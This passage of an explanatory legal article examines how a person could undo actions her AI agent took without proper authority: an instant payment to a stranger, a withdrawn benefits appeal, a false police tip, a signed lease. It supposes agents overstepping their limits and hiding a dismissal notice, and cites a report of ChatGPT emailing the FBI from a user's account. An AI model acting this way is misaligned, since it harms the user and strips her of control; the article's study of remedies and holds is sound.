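A resignation usually leaves a few weeks before the last working day to try to undo it, but an instant payment leaves no time. Wells Fargo warns customers in the May version of its online agreement that an instant bill payment typically reaches the payee within seconds, at any hour, and that nobody can cancel or change it afterwards. A single payment can be up to $50,000.

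The customer can ask for the money back, but the payee may refuse, even if the customer typed the wrong amount or paid the wrong payee. Her bank only has to send the request to the payee's bank.

This service is less risky than you might expect from its speed, because it works only in the bank's mobile app and customers can pay only participating billers that have requested money, up to the amount requested. Ana's agent worked in her browser and paid a stranger, so it must have used something else. Other instant services have fewer restrictions. Zelle, which many US banks offer, sends money to anyone with an enrolled phone number or email address, and the sender can't cancel a payment once it has gone to an enrolled recipient.

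How long Ana has depends on which kind of payment the agent chose. These are the terms at Wells Fargo:

| Payment | When the customer can cancel |
|---|---|
| Instant bill payment | Never, once it has gone |
| Wire within the US, sent at once | No right to cancel, though the bank can try |
| Consumer wire to another country | Within 30 minutes, for a full refund including fees |
| Transfer or wire scheduled for later | Until the bank starts to process it |
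| Bill paid by paper cheque | Until the payee cashes it, if the bank has had time to act |

An agent told only to pay promptly might well choose the fastest method, which gives its user the least protection. A user who can limit what the agent does would do better to allow it only to schedule payments for the next afternoon, so that she has the morning to cancel them.

The terms would also have done little to catch a wrong account number, because Wells Fargo pays a wire according to the number even if the name doesn't match. But if a customer schedules two ordinary bill payments of the same amount to the same payee on the same day, the bank sends only one, which would catch an agent that scheduled the same payment twice.

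Regulation E determines whether the bank must refund Ana. Even if the bank doesn't have to, she can still try to recover the money from the stranger. US courts generally require someone who receives money by mistake to return it, unless the sender owed it to them or they innocently changed their position because of it, for example by giving it away. In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent nearly $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, some of whom kept about $500 million. A trial judge ruled that they could keep it because Revlon owed them the money, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2022 because the debt wasn't yet due.

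Ana owes the stranger nothing, so she has a good claim if she can find them. Many small-claims courts would hear a claim for $4,800. But she may know only a phone number, and her bank's terms don't require it to tell her the stranger's name. In the UK, however, a bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money if a customer enters the wrong account details. If it fails, it must give her, on written request, the information it has that she needs to make a claim. A fraudster will usually have moved the money by then, so this works best when the recipient is honest or merely stubborn.

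### An appeal that Ana didn't mean to withdraw

Public agencies tend to have written rules for people who withdraw something and then change their minds. The US Social Security Administration treats withdrawn applications and withdrawn appeals differently.

A claimant who withdraws her whole application can cancel the withdrawal, and the application then continues. If the agency has already approved the withdrawal, she has 60 days from the date of the approval notice to cancel it, and she doesn't have to give a reason.

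Ana's agent withdrew an appeal, which is harder to restore. Suppose she was waiting for a hearing before an administrative law judge. If she asks to withdraw her request for the hearing, the judge may dismiss the case. Until the judge dismisses it, she can tell the judge that she wants to go ahead. After the dismissal, the earlier decision against her becomes binding unless the judge or the agency's Appeals Council sets the dismissal aside.

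She has 60 days from receiving the notice of dismissal to ask for this, and she has to explain why the dismissal was wrong. The agency assumes that a notice arrives five days after its date, so she would have until 5 May if the notice were dated 1 March.

Ana's case for undoing the dismissal depends heavily on whether she authorized the agent to withdraw her appeal. The regulation lets the judge dismiss when the person who asked for the hearing asks to withdraw the request. If the agent acted without her authority, Ana can argue that she never asked, so the judge had no ground for dismissal. If she told the agent to withdraw the appeal and later regretted it, the dismissal was correct and she has much less to argue. In both cases the regulation says that the judge or the Council "may" set the dismissal aside, so neither is required to.

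If that fails, she has three other options. She can file a new appeal if the original 60-day period is still running, or file late and show good cause. She can also ask the agency to reopen the decision on her benefits. It may do so for any reason within 12 months of the notice of its first decision, or for good cause, such as important new evidence, within four years (two years for the income-based programme). The Supreme Court held in *Califano v. Sanders* (1977) that courts generally can't review a refusal to reopen. Finally, she can make a new claim.

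A new claim may be worth far less than the old one, because Social Security disability benefits can generally be paid for only the 12 months before the application. Suppose the appeal would have won Ana 30 months of past benefits at $1,500 a month, or $45,000. A new claim could bring her at most $18,000 in past benefits, and possibly less, since the old decision now binds her for the period it covers.

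In England, someone who withdraws a benefits appeal from the First-tier Tribunal can apply to reinstate it. They usually have to apply within one month after the tribunal receives the withdrawal, and the tribunal decides whether to reinstate the appeal.

These periods are generous for someone who knows what has happened. But if Ana's agent withdrew the appeal through her portal account, it may also open the notice of dismissal there and file it as needing no reply. She might learn of the dismissal only when she asks why nobody has set a date for her hearing. An agency could guard against this by always sending such notices on paper as well.

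### A tip to the police

In September, Hindustan Times reported that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a user's Gmail account. Nobody has confirmed the story, but it raises the question of what Ana could do if her agent reported her neighbour for a crime he hadn't committed.

She couldn't withdraw the report the way she could withdraw an application, because the police decide what to do with a tip once they have it. If she wrote the next day to say that software had sent the tip and that she had no reason to suspect the neighbour, they might well drop the matter. They would probably keep both messages, and a correction couldn't undo a visit officers had already made to the neighbour.

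She is unlikely to have committed a crime herself. The main federal offence is "knowingly and willfully" making a materially false statement to the US federal government (18 U.S.C. § 1001), which carries up to five years in prison. In England, the offence of wasting police time also requires that the person knowingly made a false report. Neither offence covers someone who didn't know the statement existed when it reached the authorities.

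That protection ends once she knows. If an FBI agent calls on Wednesday and Ana, too embarrassed to explain, says that she saw the neighbour do it, she has made a false statement of her own. She would also be unprotected if she had told the software to report him for something she knew was untrue, because she would have arranged the lie.

The neighbour could also sue her for defamation. Since 2021, California's usual legal protection for police reports has not covered people who knew their report was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Recklessness normally requires serious doubts about the particular statement, and someone who switched off approvals to save time had no doubts about a report she had never seen. But a court might judge her differently if the agent had accused people falsely before and she had left it running.

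### When the error is made with someone else's program

The rules so far apply to one institution at a time. US law also has a general rule on errors in electronic transactions, in section 10 of UETA. It lets an individual escape the effect of an electronic record if:

1. she made an error while dealing with the electronic agent of another person;
2. that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error;
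3. she promptly tells the other person about the error and says that she didn't intend to be bound;
4. she takes reasonable steps to return whatever she received;
5. she hasn't benefited from it.

The drafters were thinking of someone who types "11" instead of "1" on a shop's website and has no chance to check the order. A shop can protect itself with a confirmation page, but it can't use its terms and conditions to take the right away.

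The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the section more broadly. It suggests that people may undo transactions made by their own purchasing agents if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. That reading would help Ana a great deal, but it leaves out the section's first condition, that the error be "made by the individual" in dealing with somebody else's program. The error on Ana's lease came from a program acting for her.

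Ana could answer with the leasing company's own argument. To bind her to the lease, the company says that the agent was her tool and that its acts were hers. If so, its error was also hers, and the agent made it while dealing with the company's signing page, which is the electronic agent of another person. A court would find it hard to accept the company's argument for the signature but reject it for the error.

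Even so, Ana would probably lose on the second condition. Signing pages usually show the whole document and ask the signer to confirm it, which gives the signer an opportunity to correct an error. The company provided that opportunity, but Ana's agent clicked through it. A court would have to decide whether Ana herself had an opportunity to correct the error when only her agent used the page.

The section also wouldn't release her from a lease if she described the agent as its maker's program and her vague instruction as an error she made in dealing with it. It would then release her from whatever she had agreed with the maker, but the company leasing to her had nothing to do with her instruction.

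Other laws have a similar gap. The 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts lets a person withdraw an input error made while dealing with another party's automated system if the system gave them no chance to correct it. A 2002 South African law has much the same rule for material errors. Neither mentions errors made by the person's own software.

Uganda's version, reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011), is stricter with people who use an electronic agent. It binds them to the contract even if they reviewed neither its terms nor the agent's actions. The Act's rule on material errors protects a person who deals directly with the other side's program, and it refers to errors made by that program. Under this Act, Ana would almost certainly owe the rent.

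The most useful remedy in Europe is the consumer's right to cancel a contract made online. In the EU and the UK, a consumer can usually do this within 14 days, without giving a reason or showing that there was a mistake. If Ana lived in Spain and had rented the machine for her own use, she could cancel the lease and would owe nothing, or at most a share of the rent if she had asked the company to start straight away. The right doesn't cover businesses or certain consumer contracts, such as hotel bookings and car hire for fixed dates. The US has no general equivalent. The federal three-day cooling-off rule covers sales at people's homes and at temporary venues, but not sales online.

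### When the other side knew of the mistake

UETA leaves errors that its section 10 doesn't cover to the ordinary law of mistake, which sometimes releases a person who made a mistake that the other side knew about. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) set out two versions of this rule in *Quoine v B2C2*, the dispute over cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. At common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. In equity, a court can set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

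At common law the mistake must concern a term of the contract. The court explained this with *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer agreed to buy a farmer's oats and then refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. The trainer had to take the oats if he merely believed they were old, even if the farmer noticed his error and kept quiet. He could refuse them only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats.

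In *Quoine*, the exchange failed to update several critical systems. Its software then closed some traders' positions and bought cryptocurrency for them at whatever price was on offer. The traders had believed they would never pay far above the market rate. The court called this a mistaken assumption about how the exchange would work, rather than a mistake about price, because both sides' programs had traded as their programmers intended.

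If Ana thought that her agent would only collect quotes, she also made a mistake about how software would behave. A court that followed *Quoine* might say that she wasn't mistaken about any term of the lease. She could reply that the programs in *Quoine* did what they were built to do, while her agent did something she had told it not to do. But that argument is about authority and doesn't depend on the law of mistake.

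Even if the traders had been mistaken about a term, they would have lost, because the firm that sold to them didn't know about the mistake. The firm's programmer, Boonen, had set the extreme price mainly to protect the firm if the market ever emptied. The court asked whether he knew that only a mistaken person would accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. It considered everything he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades.

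In the lease example, the leasing company's state of mind therefore matters. An ordinary company that offers a machine at an ordinary price knows of no mistake. But if the company had found that some agents read "$300" as the price for a year, and had laid out its page to encourage that misreading, it would have designed its program to exploit a type of mistake. The court said that this is enough even if the mistake happens later.

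If Ana phones at 8 a.m. and the company's software doesn't accept the signed form until noon, the company knows of the problem before any contract exists. It can't let the software accept the form and then claim ignorance. The court also treated someone who deliberately ignores the obvious as having actual knowledge, so a company that ignores its own alerts about agents risks being treated the same way.

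US courts are somewhat more willing to help a person whose mistake the other side didn't notice. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a California car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. A customer who didn't know about the error tried to buy the car at the lower price. The state's supreme court held that the customer had accepted the offer made by the advertisement, but it let the dealer cancel the contract because the mistake was large and made in good faith, and enforcing the sale would have been unconscionable.

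The dealer, like Ana, had relied on somebody else to pass on its terms correctly. Ana would have difficulty arguing that her lease is unconscionable, since $300 a month is a fair price for the machine and her only complaint is that she didn't want it. If the agent had ordered 400 machines, she would owe $1.44 million over the year, and her argument would be much stronger.

### What a short hold would cost

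Once an institution has acted, Ana can usually reverse the act only with someone else's agreement, or within a period that she may not know has begun. If the institution waited briefly before acting, she could withdraw the message without having to prove what she had told her agent. The institution could also call her during the wait, but the wait would help even without a call if she heard about the message in time.

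A hold does little harm to Ana's employer, because filling a job generally takes weeks and the hold delays advertising it by only one working day. The manager might worry that an employee leaving for a competitor will copy files in the meantime, but the employer can restrict her access that night and restore it the next day.

A bank has more to lose by delaying payments, because customers value speed. Suppose a bank holds 10,000 first payments to new payees, ten of which are wrong and worth $4,800 each. If customers catch five of the wrong payments during the hold, they save $24,000. The hold is worthwhile if the delay costs customers less than $2.40 a payment on average. Most people would hardly notice an hour's wait to pay a plumber, but somebody who needs to pay a hospital or complete a house purchase could lose far more than $2.40. The bank should let those customers release the payment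 by approving it in the bank's own app.

When a hold ends matters more than how long it lasts. Ana's agent paid the stranger at night, so a one-hour hold would have ended while she was asleep. If the bank had held any night-time payment to a new payee until 9 a.m. and sent the alert to her phone rather than to the mailbox her agent reads, she could have cancelled the payment that morning before it went through.

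Banks already delay some payments. Wells Fargo lets consumers cancel a transfer abroad within 30 minutes, as US rules require, and reserves the right to delay an instant payment if it suspects fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. EU law, by contrast, requires instant payments in euros to arrive within ten seconds of the order. A bank there could still offer customers a setting that limits software to ordering slower transfers.

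A hold would be easiest for the benefits agency. Appeals often take months, so waiting a week before closing one would add little to the agency's work. A claimant who did mean to withdraw would lose nothing by the wait, since she is no longer asking the agency for anything.
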